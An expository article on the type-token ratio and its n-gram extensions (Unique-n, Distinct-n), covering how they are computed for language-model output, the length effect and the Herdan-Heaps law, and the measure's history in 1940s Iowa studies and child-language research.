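# Type-token ratio and Unique-n: measuring the lexical diversity of language model output

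## Counting types, tokens and n-grams

The type-token ratio (TTR) measures how varied the words of a text are. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it equals 1 when no word recurs and falls towards 0 as words repeat. Researchers have applied it to human speech and writing since the 1940s. More recently, computer scientists began using it on text produced by language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, and extended the count from single words to sequences of two or more. This extended version is called Unique-n or Distinct-n.

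Most people who measure lexical diversity in language models suspect that generated text is repetitive or too uniform. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended queries. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a query came from about eight different models. If each model had written in its own way, all 50 would have come from one model. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues attribute much of that similarity to the shared prompt and leave open whether the hivemind is real. A separate concern is that later models learn from generated text as it spreads online. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), most measures of diversity fell over successive rounds of training on synthetic text.

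### The terms and the formula

A token is one occurrence of a unit of text, and a type is a distinct unit, counted once however often it occurs. The distinction works for any sequence of repeatable symbols. In *Zipf's law for word frequencies*, Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2014) apply it to the words of long novels and remark that it would work equally well for the notes in a piece of music.

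"Token" has a second meaning in language modeling, where it refers to the pieces of words that models read. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, now reserve the word for these pieces and call running words "instances". Researchers who study lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases in a text, mostly still use "token" in its older sense, to mean a running word.

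An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens: a unigram is one token, a bigram two, a trigram three. The runs overlap, so a text of N tokens contains N − n + 1 of them. A text of 20 words has 20 unigrams and 19 bigrams, because the last word has no successor to pair with. The measure is then

Unique-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

and with n = 1 it is the TTR. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, report its average over unigrams, bigrams and trigrams, which lets repeated phrases as well as repeated words affect a single figure.

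Distinct-n is the same formula under another name. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) uses it for n-grams of length one, two and three and calls it Distinct-k. The only real discrepancy is with the paper that introduced the name, *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), which divides the number of different bigrams by the number of generated words, while later studies divide by the number of bigrams. The difference is negligible on long texts but matters on short replies. A five-word reply has only four bigrams, so the 2015 version cannot score it above 0.8 even if no bigram repeats.

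### A passage counted by hand

Take an invented passage of 20 words:

> The ferry left at noon and the ferry came back at dusk, and the ferry crew slept on the pier.

If we ignore punctuation and capitalization, *the* occurs four times, *ferry* three times, and *at* and *and* twice each. Nine words occur once: *left*, *noon*, *came*, *back*, *dusk*, *crew*, *slept*, *on* and *pier*. That makes 13 types.

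Among the 19 bigrams, *the ferry* appears three times and *and the* twice, so there are 16 different bigrams. Among the 18 trigrams, only *and the ferry* appears twice, so there are 17 different trigrams.

| Run | Total | Different | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigrams | 20 | 13 | 0.650 |
| Bigrams | 19 | 16 | 0.842 |
| Trigrams | 18 | 17 | 0.944 |
| Average | | | 0.812 |

The ratio rises with n because a repeated trigram always contains repeated bigrams and repeated words, while a word such as *at* can repeat without forming a repeated bigram. For example, *TalkMatrix* (2026), which generates Japanese dialogue for fictional characters, reports a Distinct-1 of 0.637 and a Distinct-2 of 0.970 for the same dialogues. A unigram score from one study therefore can't be compared with a bigram score from another, and a score averaged over several n-gram sizes can be compared only with an average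 over the same sizes.

The ratio also does not reflect how the repeats are distributed. The ferry passage has seven repeats (three of *the*, two of *ferry*, and one each of *at* and *and*). A passage that used one word eight times and twelve others once would have the same 13 types, 20 tokens and TTR of 0.65, though most readers would find it far more monotonous. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, even with the same writer, so a score for 20 words is not readily comparable with a score for 200.

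### What counts as a word

The count above treated *The* and *the* as one type and left out punctuation. Jurafsky and Martin leave both choices to the task. Changing either one changes the average for the same text. If *The* and *the* are separate types, the ferry passage has 14 types, its opening bigram no longer matches the later ones, and the average rises from 0.812 to 0.846. If instead the comma and the full stop are tokens, as they usually are for language models, the passage has 22 tokens and 15 types, and the average is 0.830.

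A short passage exaggerates these effects, and they matter less when a researcher prepares every text in the same way, but the differences that studies report can also be small. *TalkMatrix* reports a gap of 0.012 in Distinct-1 between its dialogues and randomly chosen ones. That is about a third of the change in the ferry passage's average caused by treating one capital letter differently. Scores from two papers that prepared their text differently are not comparable at that precision.

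A larger choice behind these is what unit to count as a "word". It may be a spelling form, as in the ferry count, where *house* and *houses* would be two types, or a dictionary form, or lemma, which groups all the inflected forms under one headword. In James Joyce's *Ulysses*, Corral and colleagues count 26 occurrences of the form *houses* but 198 of the lemma *house*, which includes *house*, *houses*, *housed* and other forms. Switching to lemmas reduces the number of types but not tokens, so the TTR falls. The drop is probably larger in Finnish, where words take many more endings than in English.

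Some languages, such as Chinese, are written without spaces between words. Jurafsky and Martin give a Chinese sentence meaning "Yao Ming reaches the finals" that has three words by one standard, five by another, and seven units if each character is counted. *TalkMatrix* uses a program to split Japanese text into words before counting them, so its scores depend partly on where the program splits the text.

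Finally, the unit may be a subword piece, the kind of token that a language model handles. One common method of making these pieces starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary holds perhaps 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Frequent words end up whole, and rarer ones stay in parts, so that *lower* might become *low* and *er*. Most such vocabularies come from text that is mainly English, and words in other languages tend to be split more. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the 14 words of an English sentence from a recipe all stay whole, while the 16 words of its Spanish original break into 33 pieces. For the Spanish sentence, a TTR over pieces would therefore divide by about twice as many tokens as a TTR over words, and some of the pieces would recur in unrelated words. Two models with different vocabularies can also split the same sentence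 differently. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes Distinct-n over ordinary words and a related measure over the pieces of the model under study.

### Pooled scores and per-text scores

A study of a language model has hundreds or thousands of outputs, and a researcher can summarize them with a single number in two ways. One is to compute the ratio within each output and average these per-text scores. The other is to compute a pooled score, which is one ratio over the n-grams of all the outputs together. The two results can differ a good deal.

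Suppose a model produces these two sentences:

> The harbour was quiet that morning.
>
> The harbour was busy that evening.

Neither text repeats a word, so each has a Unique-n of 1 at every n-gram size, and the mean of their scores is 1. When the two texts are pooled, *the*, *harbour*, *was* and *that* each occur twice among the 12 tokens, which leaves 8 types and a ratio of 0.667. The pool has 10 bigrams, 8 of them different (0.8), and 8 trigrams, 7 of them different (0.875). The average of the three ratios is 0.781.

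The per-text mean reflects only repetition within an output, such as a model getting stuck in a loop or overusing one adjective in a story. Openings and stock phrases shared between outputs don't affect it. The pooled score falls with both kinds of repetition, but doesn't show which one caused the fall. For example, the outputs "rain, rain, rain and more rain" and "snow on snow on snow again" have no words in common, and each has three types among six tokens. The per-text mean and the pooled TTR are both 0.5, because all the repetition is within outputs.

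Part of the gap in the harbour example comes from length alone. The pool is twice as long as either sentence, and common words such as *the* have more chances to recur in a longer text. A pooled score below the per-text mean therefore does not by itself show that a model recycles its phrases. The useful comparison is between two pools of the same size.

Joining samples into one text before counting can create n-grams that the model never produced. Joining the harbour sentences, for example, adds an eleventh bigram, *morning the*. *TalkMatrix* avoids this by not letting n-grams cross from one dialogue into the next. The formula in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* also avoids it, because it collects each sample's n-grams separately before merging them.

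Many studies fall between the two methods. *TalkMatrix* pools each character's six dialogues, scores the pool, and averages the characters' scores within a scenario. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) scores each text separately, computing Distinct-n within a single string with n = 10. The ferry passage has 11 ten-word runs, all different, so it would score the maximum of 1. With n this large, little except verbatim copying of long stretches can lower the score.

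### Across-input and per-input diversity

The meaning of a pooled score depends on which prompts produced the outputs. If the two harbour sentences were answers to two different prompts, their pooled 0.781 measures across-input diversity, the variety among outputs to different prompts. If the model wrote both in answer to one prompt, it measures per-input diversity, the variety among several outputs to a single prompt. Both names are easy to confuse with the per-text score, which is calculated on a single output.

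Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both per-input and across-input diversity. They drew 16 outputs from the model for each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 scores. For across-input diversity, they scored the first output to each prompt as a single set of 500 texts. They used an n-gram measure with a correction for length. Plain Unique-n results would not be comparable, since a set of 500 texts is far longer than a set of 16 and would score lower for that reason.

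*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses older names for the same distinction, "Test Set Diversity" for responses to different prompts and "Multi-Response Diversity" for responses to a single prompt. Distinct-n began as a measure of across-input diversity, and researchers later applied it to sets of answers to one prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* does this with ten outputs per prompt.

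A model can have high diversity across inputs and low diversity per input. For example, it could write a different story for every prompt but return the identical story each time it gets the same prompt. Across inputs, it may look as varied as a human author. Per input, 16 copies of the ferry passage would have 13 types among 320 tokens, a TTR of 0.04. Kirk and colleagues found a milder version of this in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to prefer. The RLHF models gave much less varied outputs to a single prompt than models that had only learned from example answers. Across prompts, the loss was smaller and appeared on only some of the measures.

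Guo and colleagues measure only across-input diversity, using one output for each of 10,000 prompts per task, because they want to describe a model's general wording habits over a broad range of text. Their scores therefore cannot be used to tell whether a model would give the same answer twice to the same prompt.

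## The type-token ratio in the 1940s, and why it falls as a text grows

Wendell Johnson, a psychologist at the State University of Iowa who worked mainly on stuttering, introduced the term "type-token ratio" in *Language and speech hygiene* (1939). By 1944 the ratio was a central measure in his research programme on what he called language behaviour, and three of his doctoral students published studies from the programme that year. Helen Fairbanks (1944) counted words in recorded speech in *The quantitative differentiation of samples of spoken language*. Mary Bachman Mann (1944) did the same for writing in *The Quantitative Differentiation of Samples of Written Language*, and credited Johnson with the term in a footnote. John Chotlos studied the writing of schoolchildren. Johnson directed all three dissertations, Chotlos's jointly with a colleague, according to the bibliography on the Wendell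 Johnson Memorial Home Page (1963).

Earlier word counts, such as those Edward Thorndike made for teachers, pooled text from many sources to find the most common words in English. The Iowa researchers kept each person's words separate because they wanted numbers that described that person.

### Mann's life stories

Mann wanted to know whether a count could separate "adequate" from "inadequate" language. She took the "adequate" samples from 24 freshmen who had scored between the 90th and 99th percentiles on the university's entrance tests, and the "inadequate" samples from 24 patients at the state hospital at Mount Pleasant, Iowa, whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with schizophrenia. Each group had 12 men and 12 women. She deliberately did not match the groups for age, schooling or test scores, because she needed language samples that clearly differed to test whether a measure reflected the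 difference.

Everyone had to write the story of their life in at least 2,800 words. The patients took about eight hours on average and the freshmen about five. Typists copied the stories exactly. Workers then divided each one into 28 successive segments of 100 words and tallied all 134,400 words by hand.

Mann set eight rules for what counted as a word. Any group of letters with a space on each side was a word, so *Des Moines* was two words and *James A. Brown* was three. A number such as 125 counted as one word, as did a hyphenated word if Webster's dictionary hyphenated it. The workers split contractions (*didn't* became *did not*), wrote out abbreviations that stood for a single word, and corrected misspellings unless the writer seemed to have invented the word. The noun *mine* and the pronoun *mine* were separate types, but a proper noun shared a type with the common noun spelled the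 same way, so *Storm Lake* added to the counts for *storm* and *lake*.

The rule that separates parts of speech adds types and raises the ratio, while the rule that splits contractions adds tokens, many of them very common words like *not*, and lowers it. Fairbanks used essentially the same procedure, so Mann could compare her scores with Fairbanks's.

Mann computed two ratios for each person. The overall TTR is the ratio for the whole 2,800-word story. For the mean segmental TTR, she split the story into 28 segments of 100 words, calculated the ratio separately for each, and averaged the results.

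| | Patients | Freshmen |
|---|---|---|
| Mean segmental TTR (100 words) | 0.656 | 0.714 |
| Range of individual scores | 0.460–0.745 | 0.671–0.736 |
| Overall TTR (2,800 words) | 0.280 | 0.329 |
| Range of individual scores | 0.185–0.393 | 0.269–0.408 |

As a group, the freshmen scored higher on both measures, but the two groups' scores overlapped. Three patients had a higher mean segmental TTR than any freshman. On the overall TTR, no patient scored above the top freshman, and ten scored below the lowest. Mann ranked each column separately in the list of individual scores, so a row does not give one person's scores, and readers cannot tell from the list whether the three patients with the most varied segments also had the most varied stories.

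A t-test, which compares the difference between two means with the scatter around them, gave 4.20 for the segmental scores and 3.65 for the overall scores. Both are significant at the 1% level. But the test assumes that the two groups have similar variances, and the variance of the patients' segmental scores was 13 times that of the freshmen's. Mann therefore calculated a 99% confidence interval for each group's mean. The intervals for the segmental scores, 0.619 to 0.693 and 0.703 to 0.724, did not overlap. Those for the overall scores overlapped by 0.0019, though the 98% intervals did not. So the difference between these two groups is probably real, and the segmental score separates them slightly better.

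Mann also concluded that the patients varied more from one segment to the next. The test she reports doesn't establish this, because it compares the spread of the individual standard deviations within each group, not their size.

The reason for the gap between the groups is much less clear. Mann split the patients by IQ, schooling and time in hospital, found no significant differences, and took this as evidence that such factors had little influence. But the subgroups were so small (eight patients had an IQ above 100 and seven below) that only a large effect would have shown up. The patients were also about 32 on average, and most had left school years before, while the freshmen had just earned top marks on a largely verbal test. Mann warned against reading the result as a finding about schizophrenia.

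Fairbanks's results are another reason for caution. She interviewed patients and freshmen from the same two populations about 14 proverbs and recorded them without their knowledge. The mean segmental TTR was 0.568 for the patients and 0.642 for the freshmen, so the patients scored lower in speech as well as in writing. But the freshmen's speech scored a little lower than the patients' writing. The freshmen's mean was 0.07 lower in speech than in writing, a larger difference than the 0.06 between the two groups of writers. Mann thought this was because writers have time to go back and change their words. The topics also differed, but she thought that was unimportant.

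### Equal counts, and what a segment leaves out

Mann could compare her results with Fairbanks's because both had used segments of 100 words. She knew that a ratio from 2,800 words could not be compared with one from a text of a different length. She took the assumption that the percentage of different words falls as a sample grows from Carroll (1938), *Diversity of vocabulary and the harmonic series law of word-frequency distribution*, and concluded that the number of tokens "must be kept constant". This principle, fixed-size sampling, dates from the first studies that used the ratio. Miller (1951), in *Language and Communication*, traces the observation that the percentage falls to a 1917 work by Estoup.

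The mean segmental TTR was an early control for length. A 500-word letter and a 50,000-word novel both break into 100-word segments, so their mean TTRs are directly comparable. Mann checked how stable the measure was by randomly dividing each person's 28 segments into two halves, and the halves did not differ significantly in either group.

The drawback is that repetition across segments has no effect on the score. Suppose a freshman with the group's average score had written the same 100-word segment 28 times. The mean segmental TTR would still be 0.714, but the overall TTR would drop to about 0.025. In Mann's study, the two measures ranked people somewhat differently, with a correlation of 0.62 within each group.

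Johnson later distinguished four versions of the ratio, which Miller sets out. Two are the overall TTR and the mean segmental TTR, and the other two are curves. The cumulative curve gives the TTR of the whole text so far. The decremental curve gives the share of words in each new segment that have not appeared earlier. In Miller's example, a writer uses 60 different words in the first 100 and 40 new ones in the second 100, so the cumulative TTR falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the decremental TTR from 0.6 to 0.4. The decremental curve falls faster because each point excludes the earlier segments, where more of the words were new.

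In Miller's plot of Chotlos's data, the curves for children with high, average and low IQs all rise steeply at first and then flatten, with the high-IQ curve on top. Because every curve flattens, a short text from a child in the lowest group can easily have a higher TTR than a long text from a child in the highest, which is the problem such curves were meant to show. Researchers outside Iowa soon adopted the ratio, including Mildred Templin in her 1957 work on children's speech, and linguists went on to propose many corrections for length.

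Carroll had already proposed an alternative that does not drift as the text grows. Miller describes it as the average number of words between one occurrence of the most common word, usually *the*, and the next. A higher average indicates a more varied vocabulary. Mann's word lists allow a rough test. The freshmen wrote *the* 3,354 times in 67,200 words, or about 19 words between occurrences, and the patients wrote it 3,052 times, or about 21. The patients therefore score as slightly more diverse, the reverse of the TTR result. Because the index depends on one word, leaving out articles also raises the score.

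### Why new words run out

The ratio falls as a text grows because word frequencies are very uneven. In Mann's counts, ten words (*the*, *I*, *and*, *to*, *was*, *my*, *in*, *of*, *a* and *it*) made up a quarter of everything the freshmen wrote, and 96 words made up half. Once a story is a few hundred words long, most of those 96 have already occurred, so about half of each new segment adds tokens but hardly any types. New types must come from the other half, where the likelier words (*school*, *mother* and *teacher* in a life story) also appear first.

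The same thing happens if someone draws words at random from a bag. Fontanelli and Li (2025), in *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law*, use this model, in which each word *i* has a fixed probability pᵢ of turning up at every draw. The probability that one draw misses the word is 1 − pᵢ, and the probability that all N draws miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The expected number of types is then the sum, over every word in the vocabulary, of the chance that it has turned up at least once:

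expected types = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

The freshmen used *the* for about 5% of their words. At that rate, it has a 99% chance of appearing within 100 words, and once it has appeared it adds no more types. A word that makes up one in 10,000 has a 1% chance of appearing within 100 words, 24% within 2,800 and 63% within 10,000. New types therefore keep appearing as a text grows, but they come from increasingly rare words. The TTR would fall even for a writer who never tired or ran short of ideas.

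### The Herdan-Heaps law

A simple formula describes this slowdown fairly well. It carries the names of two researchers who published it separately, Herdan in 1960 and Heaps in 1978:

V = K · Nᵇ

Here V is the number of types, N is the number of tokens, and K and b are constants to be fitted to the text, with b between 0 and 1. Dividing both sides by N gives the type-token ratio:

TTR = K · Nᵇ⁻¹

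Because b is less than 1, the exponent b − 1 is negative and the TTR falls as N grows. If b were 1, new words would appear at a constant rate and the TTR would stay at K. The lower b is, the faster the TTR falls.

Mann's two group means are enough to estimate b. Her segments have 100 tokens and her stories 2,800, which is 28 times as many, so

b − 1 = ln(TTR at 2,800 ÷ TTR at 100) ÷ ln 28

For the freshmen this is ln(0.3291 ÷ 0.7135) ÷ 3.332 = −0.232, so b is about 0.77. For the patients it is ln(0.2801 ÷ 0.6559) ÷ 3.332 = −0.255, so b is about 0.74. K is 2.08 for the freshmen and 2.13 for the patients. With these constants, the formula gives a ratio for any other length. In the table below, the values at 100 and 2,800 words are Mann's measurements, and the other two columns are predictions.

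| | 100 words | 1,000 words | 2,800 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.656 | 0.364 | 0.280 | 0.202 |
| Freshmen | 0.714 | 0.418 | 0.329 | 0.245 |

Each doubling of the text cuts the ratio by about 15%, which is as large as the difference Mann was studying. If the freshmen had written about 5,600 words each instead of 2,800, their average would have fallen to 0.280, the same as the patients' score.

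The formula also gives the rate at which new words appear, which is b times the TTR. At the end of a 2,800-word story, roughly one word in four is new for the freshmen and one in five for the patients.

The length effect is just as strong in the texts people now use to evaluate language models. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) computed several scores, including some in the style of *Unique-n*, for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and for summaries of them by six models. One of the scores adds up the ratios for runs of one to four words, so its maximum is 4. Whole articles averaged 452 words and scored 2.64. The first three sentences of articles averaged 76 words and scored 3.04, although journalists wrote both. Among the models, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the lowest score, while GPT-4 wrote the shortest and had the highest. The score alone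 does not show how much of that gap comes from GPT-4's vocabulary and how much from its brevity.

### Where the power law is only approximate

The law fails for very short texts. The first word of a text is always new, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes vocabulary as growing almost as fast as the text at first and more slowly later. The constants fitted to Mann's data give a TTR above 1 for texts of fewer than about 20 words, which is impossible.

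The power law also fails for very long texts. According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), it typically holds over a few orders of magnitude of text length, after which vocabulary grows more slowly than predicted because the words still unused are increasingly rare. Brainerd (1972) supposed that the number of different words approaches a ceiling, the most a writer can effectively use in a single work, whereas a power law grows without limit.

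A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a bend in the plot shows where it breaks down. Fontanelli and Li looked for one in 20 books, from Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (23,000 words) to *War and Peace* (566,000). They followed each book from its first word to its last, which is one of three ways to state the law that Chacoma and Zanette (2020), in *Heaps' law and Heaps functions in tagged texts*, distinguish. In most of the books the line bent steadily downwards. Adding one term for the bend gave a much closer fit:

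ln V = c + α ln N + β (ln N)²

The median β was −0.021 when they spaced the data points evenly on the logarithmic scale. For *War and Peace*, α was 1.05 and β was −0.023. The local exponent, which is the equivalent of b at a given length, is α + 2β ln N. It is about 0.84 after 100 words, 0.63 after 10,000 and 0.44 at the end of the novel. Any single value of b is therefore an average over the range of lengths used to calculate it, and I would get a different value from Mann's data if her stories had been ten times as long.

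Three books followed the pattern less closely: *Ulysses*, Locke's essay on human understanding, and Pliny's *Natural History*. Pliny's encyclopedia has a sudden jump in new words somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 words, which Fontanelli and Li attribute to its changes of subject. The random-drawing model leaves out such changes because it treats every word as independent of its neighbours. In real text, a word that has just occurred is more likely to occur again soon, and a new topic brings in many new words at once.

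A power law fitted through two points on a downward-bending curve gives a TTR that is too low between them and too high outside them. If the curves for Mann's writers bent as much as the median book's, the TTR at 1,000 words would be about 0.38 for the patients and 0.44 for the freshmen, slightly higher than the power law gives. At 10,000 words it would be about 0.18 and 0.22, roughly 12% below the power law. Miller counted 6,000 types in 44,000 tokens of newspaper English, a TTR of 0.136. For a text of that length, the freshmen's power law gives 0.174 and the bent version 0.122. This is only a loose check because it compares journalists with freshmen, but it suggests that a correction for length becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the measured lengths.

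## The ratio in child-language research, from 1957

Most people who study children's speech learned of the type-token ratio through Mildred Templin's *Certain Language Skills in Children* (1957), which reported on 480 children aged three to eight. Most of the book is about other skills, such as pronouncing speech sounds and telling them apart. To measure vocabulary in conversation, Templin took 50 utterances (stretches of speech produced in one go, often shorter than a sentence) from each child and counted the different words and the total words. According to Silverman and Ratner (2002), in *Measuring lexical diversity in children who stutter*, she used the middle of each session, which gives a child time to warm up.

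Templin fixed the sample at 50 utterances because she knew that the amount of speech could affect the ratio. Many later users dropped the convention and computed the ratio on however much a child said.

Jon Miller, not the Miller who wrote *Language and Communication*, turned Templin's figures into clinical guidance in *Assessing Language Production in Children* (1981), a standard text for speech-language pathologists. He called the ratio "a handy means of quantifying vocabulary". It was a little under one half at every age in Templin's data, and Miller saw this as an advantage because clinicians could compare all children against the same value. Under his guidance, a child who scored well below one half probably had a language-specific deficiency.

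The ratio can be misleading when a child says very little. *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children's Spoken Language* (Yang, Rosvold and Bernstein Ratner, 2022) gives the example of a child who barely talks and says four words in a session, only two of them distinct. The ratio is 0.5, which is higher than the average for any age group in Templin's study.

### Why the ratio stood still

Children learn thousands of words between the ages of three and eight, so a measure of vocabulary that stays the same over those years should have raised suspicion. Templin's mean ratio stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 at every age, while the number of different words in 50 utterances nearly doubled. Richards (1987) made this the centre of his criticism in *Type/Token Ratios*. In other studies, too, the ratio often failed to separate children at very different stages of development, and it could even fall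 as children got older.

Brian Richards, then at the University of Bristol, attributed the nearly constant ratio across ages in Templin's data to differences in the number of tokens. Fifty utterances from an eight-year-old contain far more words than 50 from a three-year-old, and the ratio falls as the word count rises. This fall nearly cancels the increase from the older children's larger vocabulary.

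Her averages for the youngest and oldest groups show the size of each effect. The three-year-olds used about 93 different words out of 205, and the eight-year-olds about 167 out of 379. Average utterance length had grown from about 4 words to 7.6. To compare the groups at the same length, the eight-year-olds' samples have to shrink to 205 words. The Herdan-Heaps law gives a rough estimate, with the exponent of 0.77 from Mann's freshmen:

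167 × (205 ÷ 379)^0.77 ≈ 104 different words

| | Age 3 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total words in 50 utterances | 205 | 379 |
| Different words in 50 utterances | 93 | 167 |
| TTR for 50 utterances | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Estimated different words in 205 | 93 | 104 |
| Estimated TTR at 205 words | 0.45 | 0.51 |

At equal length, the older children use more different words. The estimate is rough because the exponent comes from adults' writing, but an exponent of 0.70 would still give only 0.53. The number of different words in 50 utterances rose by 80%, but at equal length the rise is only 12 to 17%. Most of the apparent growth comes from older children saying more in each utterance. The count over 50 utterances therefore exaggerates the growth in lexical diversity, while the ratio hides it.

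Richards recommended giving every child the same number of tokens instead of the same number of utterances, as the Iowa researchers had done in the 1940s. He also examined a separate measure of verb diversity and considered how function words, such as *the*, *is* and *on*, affect the ratio. These words matter in young children's speech because leaving them out raises the score. If one child says "the dog is on the bed and the cat is on the chair", and another says "dog bed, cat chair", the first has 8 types in 13 tokens, a ratio of 0.62. The second has 4 types in 4 tokens, a ratio of 1, despite using a smaller vocabulary and less grammar.

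Comparing children at equal token counts may understate growth a little. Yang and colleagues point out that fewer topics fit into a fixed number of words as sentences get longer. At Templin's averages, 100 words would cover about 24 utterances from a three-year-old but only 13 from an eight-year-old, so the older child has fewer chances to change the subject and bring in new words.

### How many words a score needs

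Even with equal samples, a score is useful only if the same child would get about the same score on another day or in another part of the conversation. Hess, Sefton and Landry (1986) tested this with 83 children aged three, four and five. They collected 50 utterances from each child and took nine portions of each sample: four successive segments of 50 words, two of 100, the first 150 words, the first 200, and the whole sample. They computed five ratios for each portion, the plain TTR and four variants that linguists had designed to reduce the effect of length.

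They concluded that nobody should compare any of these ratios across samples of different lengths. They also judged the reliability of samples of 50 and 100 words too low for research or clinical use. Reliability runs from 0, where a child's score on one sample doesn't help predict the score on the next, to 1, where it predicts that score perfectly. Samples needed 350 words to reach a minimum reliability of 0.70.

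The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how a test's reliability grows with its length, can be applied to these samples. If 350 words give a reliability of 0.70, then 100 words give about 0.40 and 50 words about 0.25. Templin's samples from three-year-olds, at 205 words, would have a reliability of about 0.58. The formula treats extra words like extra questions on an exam, which is only roughly right because the ratio changes with length, but shorter samples clearly leave a lot of noise. Mann's study suffered less from this because she averaged many segments for each person, which a clinician with one short recording of a quiet two-year-old can't do.

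Hess, Haug and Landry (1989) later studied 52 school-age children. Silverman and Ratner list both Hess studies among those that found lower ratios in larger samples, so the problem persists at school age.

Silverman and Ratner's own study shows how the choice of measure can change a research finding. Researchers disagreed about whether young children who stutter have weaker vocabularies than other children. The answer matters for theories in which fluency breaks down when the demands of talking exceed a child's abilities. The study compared 15 children who had recently begun to stutter with 15 fluent children of the same age and sex, whose mothers had similar schooling. Each child played with a parent and a standard set of toys. The recordings ranged from 92 to 2,329 words.

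On a standard picture-naming vocabulary test, the children who stuttered scored lower, averaging 109 against 121. Vocd, a program that estimates diversity by repeatedly sampling words from a transcript, also showed a difference between the groups, but the TTR did not. Vocd scores correlated well with the vocabulary test, while TTR scores did not. When Silverman and Ratner used whole recordings, the correlation between the TTR and vocd was only 0.02, although both are supposed to measure the same thing. It rose to 0.34 when they computed the TTR on only the middle 50 utterances. With 30 children, the 0.34 correlation could still be chance, and the gap on the vocabulary test only just reached significance. Still, vocd agreed with an independent vocabulary test on the same children, which is better evidence for it than an argument from its mathematics.

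### The 2022 comparison

Nan Bernstein Ratner, the second author of the stuttering study, returned to the question twenty years later in a paper by Yang and colleagues, with far more data. The paper used 946 samples from typically developing children and 504 from children with delayed speech, including late talkers and children with Down syndrome. All the children were between two and six years old, spoke North American English and were recorded while playing with one adult and some toys. The transcripts came from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations with children.

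The study compared four measures: the TTR of everything the child said, if that was at least 10 words; the number of different words (NDW) in 100 words; vocd, which needs at least 50 words; and the moving-average TTR (MATTR), which is the average ratio over a 10- or 25-word window that slides through the transcript. A useful clinical measure should rise with age in typical children and separate them from delayed children of the same age.

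| Measure | Typical children, ages 2 to 6 | Delayed compared with typical |
|---|---|---|
| TTR | flat or falling | delayed children scored higher |
| NDW in 100 words | rose | little difference until nearly 6 |
| vocd | rose | delayed children scored lower throughout |
| MATTR | levelled off, then fell after about 4 | some difference before about 4 |

Vocd was the only measure to pass both tests. The TTR was misleading for diagnosis, because a clinician who relied on it would have cleared many children with a known impairment and flagged many without one. The likely reason, which Richards gave, is that delayed children say less and leave out more function words, and both raise the ratio. The TTR also fell as children's grammar improved, which fits this explanation.

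The gap between the first two rows comes more from sample length than from the difference between a ratio and a count. Silverman and Ratner point out that on samples of equal size, the TTR is just the number of different words divided by that size. NDW in 100 words is therefore the TTR at 100 words multiplied by 100. Yang and colleagues found that the same measure fell or stayed flat with age when children's samples varied in length, and rose when the samples were equally long, as Richards predicted.

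Using samples of equal length did not make the count a good diagnostic test, though. One explanation, already given by Hess and colleagues, is that a 100-word sample is too short to score one child reliably, and scores in the 2022 study varied widely. The 100-word minimum also excluded the children who said least, who were probably among the most delayed, and this may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Earlier studies had been more encouraging. For example, Watkins and colleagues (1995) found in a study of 75 preschoolers that NDW in 100 words rose with age and identified children with limited vocabulary.

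The weak result for MATTR also depends on the setting. Yang and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Kapantzoglou and colleagues in which bilingual children with and without language impairment told stories. MATTR with a 50-word window was the best measure for telling the groups apart, ahead of vocd and far ahead of plain TTR. Toy play is less uniform than storytelling, and windows of 10 or 25 words leave little room for a word to recur.

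### Toys and longer sentences

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the best measure was really measuring vocabulary. They took 32 typically developing children aged about two and a half to four, who had played with a parent and a standard set of toys, and counted how many toys each pair had actually used. Using regression, they estimated the separate effects of the number of toys, the child's score on a picture vocabulary test, and the mean length of the child's utterances in morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. (*Dogs* has two morphemes, *dog* and *-s*.)

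Each additional toy went with a vocd score about 4 points higher, even among children with the same vocabulary score and utterance length. Each additional morpheme per utterance went with about 7.6 points more, about the same as two extra toys. New toys bring new words (a doctor's kit prompts *needle* and *sick*, a toy kitchen *soup*), so the speech of a child who moves from toy to toy will look more diverse than that of a child who spends the session building a tower. Nobody assigned the toys at random, so more talkative or more curious children may simply have picked up more of them.

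Only utterance length had a significant effect on the TTR, and the effect was in the wrong direction. Each additional morpheme lowered the ratio by 0.064, more than the whole range of Templin's averages from age three to age eight. This fits the estimate from her figures above, in which longer utterances were enough to hide the growth in vocabulary.

The first part of the study recommended vocd partly because it showed almost no correlation with grammar. The effect of utterance length on vocd casts some doubt on that reason. The two results come from different samples and methods, and the second sample is small, but they leave open how much of vocd's success comes from vocabulary and how much from general language growth.

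### Advice to clinicians, and what they do

Yang and colleagues say that nobody should use the TTR on young children's conversation, in research or in the clinic. They prefer to identify delayed children with standardized vocabulary tests or, for the youngest, checklists that parents fill in, because neither depends on which toys were in the room. Recordings of speech are still useful for planning treatment, and for that purpose they suggest looking at how rare a child's words are and whether the child uses them correctly. In one small study they cite, delayed children used as many different words as other children but made more errors with them.

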